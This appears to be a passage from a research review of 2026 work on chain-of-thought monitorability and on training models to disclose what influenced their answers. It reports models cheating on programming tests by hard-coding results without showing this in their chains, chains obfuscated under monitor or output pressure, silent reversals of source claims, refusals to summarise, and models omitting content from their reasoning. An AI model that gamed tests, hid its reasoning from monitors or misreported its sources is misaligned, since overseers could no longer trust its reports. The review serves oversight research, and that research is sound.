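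draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the models that developers later build from them, and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models. The post goes on to say that improvements in perplexity lead to these gains. A correlation between models can't quite establish that, because base models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have seen more data. Most other abilities improve along with perplexity too, including reasoning with a chain.

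OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability "imperfect proxies for monitorability". No-CoT capability measures what reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and controllability measures what it can leave out of its written reasoning when told to, but neither measures what it leaves out in ordinary use. Dhoot found that models that could have used a hint without writing a chain of thought usually mentioned the hint anyway.

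Architecture matters mainly because of depth. An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once per token, while a looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer runs the same layers several times. If a block of 20 layers runs three times, the model can do 60 layers of computation before producing a token while storing parameters for only 20. It can then do some work internally that would otherwise have appeared in the chain of thought.

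Pretraining accounts for only part of recent progress. OpenAI has proposed pacing AI development by capping perplexity. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress such a cap would leave unaffected. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Much of this section's question therefore concerns what developers do to a model after pretraining.

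### Rewards for right answers

OpenAI's findings about reinforcement learning have become less reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to have made them much harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with model size but fell with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. But the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The December result concerned monitorability, so it could be consistent with the November one. The March result is harder to reconcile with the November one, unless the effect depends on what the model is rewarded for.

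Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested that dependence directly in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They used two small models that could already write long chains of reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained copies of each for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these, and rewarded only correct answers and correct format. During training, they tested the models on questions with planted hints and had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, read the chains and judge whether the hint had changed the answer.

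They scored the chains by a measure that *Monitoring monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind the December results, also uses:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

This is the square of Hase and Potts's G-mean, where TNR is 1 − FPR. A monitor that ignored the chain and flagged half the answers at random would score 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 0.

Averaged over both models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge, the score changed as follows:

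| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Training for correct answers made chains of thought easier to monitor, even though the reward didn't include monitorability. Earlier researchers had called this effect a "free gift", but it depended on the training data. Training on science slightly reduced Qwen3-4B's monitorability on science questions and considerably reduced it on code.

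Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes early, but their way of measuring it exaggerates this. They calculate the early gain as the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, while for the late gain they count only improvement beyond that best score. Even if the scores had only fluctuated randomly, this method would have shown early gains, and they would have been larger than the late gains.

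Instruction-following data, in which the model has to satisfy stated constraints, helped even when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, another 600 steps of instruction following brought Qwen3-4B to a peak of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the copy that never saw such data. For the smaller model the figures were 0.566 and 0.420. (The first copy in each pair trained for 1,200 steps and the second for 800, so the comparison isn't quite even.)

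Capability and monitorability were only weakly related. On mathematics, the smaller model tended to become easier to monitor as its scores improved, while Qwen3-4B tended to become harder to monitor. Training on instruction following alone improved monitorability, but it was the main exception to the steady capability gains from other kinds of training. Combining all four kinds of training did well on both measures, which suggests that in this case a developer could have had the more monitorable model without giving up capability.

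Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt, where the hint was, rather than to greater reliance on the chain of thought. Attention from the answer back to the reasoning often fell as monitorability rose. A model could mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, more often without its answer depending any more on its written reasoning.

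This helps to explain an apparently opposite result. According to Basu and Chakraborty, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. The *RFEval* benchmark inserts counterfactual reasoning into the model's output and examines what the model does with it, whereas Xiong and colleagues altered the question and asked whether a monitor could tell. The first test is closer to measuring reliance and the second to measuring disclosure. Training could easily improve one and damage the other. But the models and questions also differed, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same training run.

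Basu and Chakraborty read Han's result as showing that rewards for correctness "actively encourage unfaithful reasoning", but their own step-removal test gives evidence for the opposite. On school mathematics, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers 91% to 93% of the time when reasoning steps were removed, slightly more often than o4-mini and far more often than most general-purpose models. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

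That comparison is weak evidence for either side. DeepSeek made the two distilled models by training other models to imitate R1's output, and did not use reinforcement learning on them. xAI had not told Basu and Chakraborty whether Grok-4's reasoning mode had this training, so they classified it as lacking it based on how it behaved in their test. Groups sorted by behaviour are bound to behave differently. Xiong and colleagues avoided both problems by following one model through training.

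Other studies examine the quality of the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers guarantees neither that someone could check the chain step by step nor that the chain affects the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, some of which had misleading captions. It counted a response as faithful if its reasoning was correct and agreed with the final answer. The share of faithful responses generally drifted down during training on the basic data and did not keep pace with accuracy. Rewarding correct answers only when they came with a consistent chain did not solve the problem, because training collapsed onto shortcuts. A chain can pass this test without having produced the answer, so the test measures soundness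 more than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

An outcome reward does not depend on whether the chain of thought is faithful, which may be why the results vary with the data and the test. It can still do harm if it rewards the wrong thing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces some loss of monitorability to rewards that don't match what the developer wanted.

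### Rewards that reach the text

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* refers its readers to a Google DeepMind paper that offers a way of telling safe rewards from dangerous ones, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the developer rewards both the answer $a$ and the chain $c$:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(a) + R_{\text{text}}(c)$$

The effect on faithfulness depends on how the task reward and the text reward relate. They are aligned if the same behaviour earns both, as when a model has to write out a large multiplication to get it right and the developer also rewards it for writing out the steps. They are orthogonal, or independent, if earning one has no bearing on the other, as when the text reward concerns only writing style. They conflict if the text reward penalises the model for describing the behaviour that earns the task reward. For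 example, if the task reward favours the answer that a professor suggested, and the text reward penalises any mention of the professor, the model earns most by following the professor without saying so. Training would then make the chain of thought a less accurate record of what produced the answer, whereas aligned rewards could make it more accurate.

The scheme is appealing because a developer can ask this question before training begins. The categories may be less clear-cut in practice. DeepSeek's reward for writing in one language seems independent of the task, yet it slightly reduced performance. Whether writing out the steps is aligned with the task also depends on the model, since a stronger one may not need them.

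Training can also affect a model's chain of thought when nobody means to reward it. OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can produce chains containing bad behaviour that the monitor no longer detects, and proposed judging only the output instead. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can fail too. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start writing safe-looking chains. And since the answer depends on the text before it, a safe-looking chain may make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes two remedies.

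Developers sometimes grade chains of thought by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had done this while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. The models that scored each response had access to the chain of thought as well as the output. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that Anthropic made the same mistake with models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

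These incidents are mildly encouraging, but they don't show how much deliberate training pressure would make a chain of thought less faithful, because a chain that a grader happens to see may have little effect on the grade.

### Alignment training and the source text

Training for good behaviour can make a model depart from its task without telling the user. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" differently from the other work here, to mean true to the text that the user supplied. A summary is faithful if it reports what the source claims, even when the claim is false, with or without a separate disclaimer.

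Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that were alike except for the central claim. In one version the claim agreed with what models believe, and in the other it contradicted it. They had 22 versions of models from eight families summarise both, and measured the difference:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate(confirming)} - \text{FaithRate(opposing)}$$

Every model had a positive gap when asked for a summary directly, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was larger in larger models, rising from 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion. It was near zero on political and historical questions, where models have no settled belief.

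For some models, Zahraei and colleagues could examine successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 had a gap of 4.2 points. The gap rose to 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The researchers say that the final stage, which uses outcome rewards, brings a partial recovery. The gap did fall in the smaller Tulu 3, from 26.1 to 23.2 points, but in the larger one it ended at 31.4.

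The kind of failure also changed. On documents about safety and social topics, the larger Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after it. For example, a user might supply a document saying a large study found a common vaccine dangerous, and receive a summary saying the study found it safe. This would badly mislead a researcher compiling false claims about vaccines, though someone who only wanted accurate health information might be glad of it.

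The FaithGap does not distinguish silent reversals of a claim from open refusals, which don't mislead the user about what the source claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time.

Asking for a chain of thought did not restore faithfulness to the source, and it widened the gap for the larger Llama from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o failed, its chain was mostly about structure and style, with no mention of the change to the claim. Claude's chains usually contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by a refusal to report it. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern the most dangerous in practice because the reasoning looks responsible. But such a chain at least shows that the summary departs from the source and gives a reason. If that reason is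 the real one, the chain is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense even though the summary is unfaithful to its source, whereas GPT-4o's failures are unfaithful in both respects.

The term "alignment-induced unfaithfulness" may also overstate the role of safety training. In a controlled run without safety data, fine-tuning still produced a gap of 8.7 points, and DPO added 11.5. Raters could teach a model to correct its sources just by preferring accurate answers.

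### GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported, citing inside sources, that the model used recurrent depth and that this design would make some or all of its reasoning invisible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to avoid a race towards unmonitorability set off by confused reporting. He said that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of an article by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, recounts the dispute in its introduction.

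This limits how much looping could have added, but it doesn't settle whether Astra uses it. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treated the design as a rumour in September, and draganover was still qualifying the claim with "reportedly" in December.

The evidence that monitorability has declined is stronger than the evidence for why. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning traces have become less monitorable in the model's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI uses monitoring of Astra in the same card as key evidence that the model is aligned. If the traces have become less informative, finding no problems in them is weaker evidence of alignment. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it makes for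 treating a system as safe.

Critics disagree about what went wrong. Before the release, Marcus (2026) responded to The Information's report in *Red Alert*, warning that the new technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes part, but not all, of the change to greater capability. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that Pachocki co-authored Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

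Raschka doubts that looping is responsible. He thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs a shorter scratchpad. He observes that in OpenAI's previous model family, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens.

In December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it used more computation. If Luna is the smaller model, the comparison may count against Raschka. He reasonably explains why reasoning chains get shorter, but a model may leave out steps it no longer needs to write down, which is a problem for people who have to learn from the chains.

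The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra and other models and published its results on 2 December 2026. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

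At the rate Ward and colleagues found, one doubling a year, the jump from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years, although their tasks were different. The jump seems too large for depth alone to explain if Pachocki's factor of two is right, but minutes of a student's time don't convert neatly into transformer layers. Better pretraining, which OpenAI's November study links to the same ability, is at least as plausible a cause as depth.

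AISI also tested how well models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI gave no figures for how often models omit content like this in ordinary use.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the full report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) presents the findings to a wider audience. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

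## Can models be trained to state their reasons faithfully, and what does it cost?

Models can be trained to state their reasons more faithfully, at least for the kinds of influence that the training covers. Several methods from 2026 made models much more likely to disclose what had changed their answers. Where researchers checked accuracy, it usually fell by no more than two points, and sometimes it rose. The improvement carries over to new questions and often to new hints, but rarely to a different kind of influence. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a flagship commercial model.

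Prompting a model to reason faithfully would take fewer resources than training it to, but it doesn't work very well. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but removing one changed the answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the standard prompt. Hase and Potts had more success with disclosure when they described their test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt, but training the model still beat the best prompt by 25 points.

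### Learning only through the chain

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an update strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer, including shortcuts that run straight from the question to the answer. Jia and colleagues change the update so that the learning has to go through the chain of thought, and leave the rewards and the sampled attempts as they were. Their most successful version, CoT Gradient, changes how each linear layer of the network treats a token $t$ during the update:

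$$\mathbf{y}_t = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W} + \mathbf{b} & \text{if } t \text{ is in the chain} \\ \mathbf{x}_t\,\text{sg}(\mathbf{W}) + \mathbf{b} & \text{if } t \text{ is in the question or the answer} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the row of numbers that represents the token, $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the layer's output, and $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the layer's parameters. The operator sg, short for "stop gradient", makes the training software treat $\mathbf{W}$ as a constant. This doesn't change the layer's output, but it means that only the chain's tokens can directly change $\mathbf{W}$. If a model earns a reward by copying a professor's guess from the question into the answer, the update can't directly strengthen the copying, only what the model did while writing the chain.

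Jia and colleagues first tried this on Gemma 3 1B, using arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, and few of its chains of thought contained the guess. Under CoT Gradient, far more chains of thought contained the guess, and the model got more questions right when the professor was wrong.

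The experimenters then changed the guess, either in the question or in the chain, and measured how far each change shifted the answer:

$$\frac{|KL_{\text{chain}}| - |KL_{\text{question}}|}{|KL_{\text{chain}}| + |KL_{\text{question}}|}$$

The score is positive when the chain matters more. It became increasingly negative during ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient.

This is weaker evidence of disclosure than it seems, because Jia and colleagues counted the guess as mentioned if its number appeared anywhere in the chain. When a model follows the professor, its answer is the same number as the guess, so a chain that only states the answer counts as mentioning the guess. Editing that number in the chain would also change the answer, so the model would be relying on its chain, but a reader might learn nothing about the professor from it.

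In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests it could see. With every training method, including CoT Gradient, it learned to hard-code the expected results in a lookup table, so it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its chains discussed general debugging and almost never showed the table, but after CoT Gradient they usually did. A 12-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. In one example, the chain contains a draft of the cheating code, which is enough for a monitor to detect the cheating but doesn't explain why the model cheated.

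The third experiment is the most informative about whether the method reduces accuracy. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with CoT Gradient on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, and its accuracy matched that of standard training throughout. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. Both versions of the model followed the hints about equally often. Among the answers that followed a hint, explicit acknowledgements became rarer as standard training went on but held steady with CoT Gradient. Counting explicit acknowledgements avoids the problem with matching numbers, so this is the best evidence that the method improves disclosure. The improvement also extended to a kind of manipulation that was absent from training.

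*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, fine-tuning models on altered chains, biased instructions and empty instructions so that the answer depends on the chain rather than the instruction. It also constrains the models while they answer. It reports an average relative gain in faithfulness of 37% over the strongest earlier methods, with competitive accuracy.

### Rewarding chains that predict the output

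Another approach is to reward a chain for carrying information about what the model goes on to do. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* samples $n$ chains $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for a question $x$, each followed by an output $o_i$, and gives run $i$ the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model itself gives to output $o_i$ after the question and chain $z_k$, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high when an output is likely after its own chain and less likely after the others.

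Suppose a model writes four chains about why Jordan stayed late. Two support A and two support B, and each makes the answer it supports 90% likely. The average probability of B over the four chains is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.5, so a run that answers B after a chain supporting B gets a reward of ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four chains made B 90% likely, the reward would be ln(0.9/0.9), which is zero.

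The reward encourages chains to show why one run differs from another, but not why the model always answers the same way. If the word "secretly" leads the model to answer B every time, the reward is zero whether or not the chains mention the word. Long outputs such as computer programs provide more training signal, because two runs rarely produce the same output.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, introduced this kind of reward and proved a further limit on it. Let $I_{\text{output}}$ be the information that a chain adds about the output, beyond what the question already reveals. Part of it, $I_{\text{property}}$, concerns the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. The remainder, $I_{\text{rest}}$, concerns everything else about the output:

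$$I_{\text{output}} = I_{\text{property}} + I_{\text{rest}}$$

Training raises the total, but could do so by raising $I_{\text{rest}}$ alone. The chain would then reveal more about the program's variable names, for example, but no more about whether the program cheats. A monitor benefits only from $I_{\text{property}}$, because reading the chain can improve the accuracy of even an ideal monitor by at most $\sqrt{2\,I_{\text{property}}}$.

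There is also a risk that the model raises its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings that no reader would know. *Monitorability Is Trainable* therefore adds a constraint:

$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{cond}}_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \epsilon$$

This limits how far the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, can move from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in the outputs that follow a given question and chain. The trained model may write different chains, but each chain should still lead to roughly the same outputs as it would in the original model. The constraint penalizes new private meanings but doesn't rule them out. It also protects accuracy. In one comparison on GPQA Diamond, a model trained with the constraint got 46.6% of questions right using 515 tokens per chain, while a model trained without it got 27.4% right using 1,931.

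The main test of the method began by making a model less monitorable. Developers often train models to write shorter chains because shorter chains are cheaper, but a short chain can leave out what a monitor needs. The researchers put GPT-OSS-120B through 200 steps of such compression. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then graded the chains from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the necessary reasoning and whether a person could follow it. The combined score on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The researchers next trained the compressed model with the new reward, still on GPQA questions, and measured how much of the lost monitorability came back and how much of the saving in tokens remained:

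| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy before compression | After compression | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

On all three sets, the recovered model was more accurate than the compressed one. The larger cost came from the compression itself, which took 19 points off the AIME score. (The paper calls the effect of compression on performance "slight".)

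The recovery on GPQA Diamond is about 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same chains, and their grades showed nearly the same gain. But a control model that was rewarded for every token in its chain was competitive in this experiment, so some of the recovery may come from writing more.

Chain length doesn't explain the results in the other experiments. One experiment started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned in earlier training to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its chains. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating at first and 37.4% after training with the new reward, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training with the length reward produced chains of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor became better at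 predicting whether a small model would answer safely, even though the model's chains had become about 11% shorter.

Some of these gains come from changes in behaviour. The programming model cheated in 86.3% of cases before the training and 26.6% after, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls such a change in behaviour "replacement". It uses "revelation" for cases where the model behaves as before but describes its behaviour more openly in its chain of thought. Both help a developer, but only revelation shows that a model has learned to report what it was already doing.

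The evidence that the training makes models rely more on their reasoning chains is mixed. Cutting the chain short affected the result more than before in the programming experiment, but not on the harmful requests. For the compressed GPT-OSS-120B, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, which is well within the margin of error.

### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

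Cheah and colleagues train directly for disclosure by turning their inserted-word test into a reward. Besides single words such as "secretly", they insert biased remarks ("My teacher believes the answer is A"). Write $\mathcal{I}$ for "the insertion changed the answer" and $\mathcal{M}$ for "the explanation mentions it", which a program checks by searching the text. The reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{M} \iff \mathcal{I}\}$$

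The model earns 1 when its explanation mentions an insertion that mattered or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data mattered, so always mentioning them or never mentioning them would earn only 0.5 on average. Training updates the model based only on the explanations.

Phi, the correlation between influence and mention, started near zero. Training raised it to 0.664 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 in Qwen3 8B for biased remarks, and to 0.536 and 0.404 respectively for random words. The improvement carried over to question sets not seen in training, with scores of up to 0.691, but barely carried over from one kind of insertion to the other. After training on random words, Llama reached 0.178 on biased remarks, while Qwen3 did not improve. Training on biased remarks did not help either model with random words.

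Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but their explanations still left out the influences they could identify, often claiming that the word had no effect. Being able to detect an influence and being disposed to report it therefore seem to be separate skills. (The scores for biased remarks in this experiment are identical, to three decimal places, to those for disclosure, so one pair may be a copying error.)

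A score of 0.536 still leaves many errors. If false mentions and omissions were equally common, the explanations would be right about 77% of the time on balanced data, where half the inserted words change the answer. Far fewer words matter outside the experiment. On the dataset where only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, the same error rates would mean that about 96% of the inserted words mentioned in explanations had made no difference. A model trained on balanced data might have to mention inserted words much less often before users could rely on its explanations.

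Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before they trained the model, and didn't update those labels afterwards. Training may have moved the model's decisions towards the old labels, which would raise Phi without improving the explanations.

### Rewriting the chains that mislead

Hase and Potts use a stricter test of what a chain tells its reader. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, runs in rounds:

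1. Have the model answer a question with and without a cue, such as a user's opinion.
2. Have a second model, the simulator, read the chain written with the cue and predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, keep the chain as a good example.
4. If it is wrong, have the first model rewrite its chain to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Keep the original chain as a bad example.
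5. Train on both kinds of example, then start again with the updated model.

The training minimises

$$L = -R\,\log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of a good chain $r^+$ and its answer $y^+$, and the second lowers the probability of a bad chain $r^-$ and its answer $y^-$. The weight $R$ depends on whether the chain helped or misled the simulator. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

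One question asks whether a woman was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view in its chain of thought but justified answering no by saying the offence was minor. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said it would normally answer yes, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. Hase and Potts reward only an accurate report of the evidence a model uses and take no position on which evidence it should use, so the method does not target the model's deference to the user.

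The G-mean, which combines how often the monitor catches influenced answers with how often it avoids false alarms, rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Larger models gained more. On kinds of cue absent from training, Qwen3-4B rose from 35% to 61% and Qwen3-235B from 35% to 70%.

Rewriting also reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone, which relies on the model producing a faithful chain by chance, took more than ten. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, but rewriting left it at 133, so disclosure doesn't have to make reasoning longer.

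Turpin and colleagues (2025) earlier proposed a simpler version, verbalisation fine-tuning. A language model rewrites the chains of thought in which a monitor missed the cue, and the model being trained imitates the results. In Hase and Potts's comparison, this raised the G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for their own method. One difference is that their method also trains on cases where the cue had no effect, so the model has to learn when not to mention it. Hase and Potts ran the comparison themselves and had more reason to tune their own method.

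Their method hardly helped with cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the G-mean rose from 53% to 57%. The simulator's accuracy at predicting answers to more varied questions, such as the same question about a different substance, rose by only about 2 points, and some of that gain came from the model answering more consistently. Training on cues didn't help with these varied questions, or vice versa.

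### What the training costs

| Method | Models | Gain | Change in accuracy | Added tokens or computation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT Gradient (Jia and colleagues) | Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B; Qwen2.5 7B | Acknowledgement of followed hints holds steady instead of declining | None visible on ordinary mathematics at 7B | More work per update | Yes, to hints absent from training |
| Informative chains (*Monitorability Is Trainable*) | Compressed GPT-OSS-120B (main test) | 56.3% of lost monitorability recovered | +1.2 to +5.4 points over the compressed model | Gives back about 20% of the token savings | Yes, but weaker on AIME |
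| Mention only if true (Cheah and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen3 8B | Phi from near zero to as much as 0.664 | Not measured | 16 explanations per training prompt; shorter explanations afterwards | To new questions; barely to another kind of insertion |
| Counterfactual simulation (Hase and Potts) | gpt-oss-120b; Qwen3 4B, 30B and 235B | G-mean up 31 to 48 points on four sets | Usually down 1 to 2 points | A second model during training; chains no longer | To new cues and questions; not to cues against an answer |

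Hase and Potts suspect that they could remove the small loss of accuracy by also rewarding correct answers, which they did not do. They trained the model on some of its own answers to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable, but did not favour correct ones. Nobody knows whether disclosure would still improve if correct answers were rewarded too.

Most of the extra computation happens during training, so a developer does it only once. CoT Gradient adds computation in proportion to what the network's linear layers already do. Two related methods that block attention from the answer to the question need much more computing resources on long texts, and Jia and colleagues could not run them in the 7-billion-parameter experiment. The informative-chain reward needs no extra samples but requires scoring every output under every chain, so eight attempts at a question need 64 scorings.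 A small demonstration of counterfactual simulation training costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours.

Longer chains are a recurring cost, because users pay for them with every question. When *Monitorability Is Trainable* applied its method to GPT-OSS-120B without compressing it first, the average chain on GPQA Diamond grew from 71 sentences to 81 with a tight constraint and to 115 with a looser one. Accuracy there changed by less than a point either way. By Leike's measure, the tax is very roughly 14% with the tight constraint and 62% with the looser one, so it depends largely on which constraint the developer chooses.

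A developer can also try to stop ordinary training from making the chain of thought harder to monitor. The two remedies tested in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* improved both monitorability and task performance over regular training.

### Whether the models learn to report or to recite

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make a general practice of this kind of training. They want models to learn from groups of related answers instead of from one answer at a time. For two related questions $x_1$ and $x_2$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, training would maximise

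$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is higher when the answers fit together. For a faithful chain, $x_2$ is the question with a factor changed that the chain called decisive, and $\phi$ checks whether the model then behaves as the chain implied. Flattery, contradictory beliefs and misplaced confidence fit the same formula. Pres and colleagues admit that a model could satisfy it uselessly, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and that consistency might reduce performance where flexibility helps. They think a model that could reliably explain itself would be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work.

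Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to consistency tests also applies to training. In its chain of thought about the donut, the trained model correctly states that the user's opinion decided the answer, but it also describes a deliberate choice to defer. The opinion may instead have made "no" seem more reasonable, as it may have done before training, and the model may have learned to add an admission that it deferred in such cases. The simulator would make the same correct prediction either way. Hase and Potts measure whether the model discloses the opinion's influence, but they don't test whether the answer relies on that admission.

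The pattern of transfer suggests that the models learn something between a stock phrase and a general ability to report their reasons. They do well on new cues with few false alarms, which memorising a phrase would not explain. But they have trouble with a note that says an option is wrong, which a model with a general sense of what influences its answers should be able to handle. Gains on one measure of faithfulness also may not carry over to another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares training for faithfulness as measured by tests on the text with training for faithfulness as measured by tests on the parameters, and finds the two related but asymmetric.

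Much of this work uses language models as judges, and the risk that they reward a chain for sounding good varies. The judge of the compressed chains scored completeness and clarity, and three judges from different companies could all favour the same agreeable style. Hase and Potts's simulator has to predict an answer that the model really gives, so sounding good isn't enough for a chain to score well. Cheah and colleagues' word search is unaffected by how persuasive a chain sounds, though it misses synonyms.

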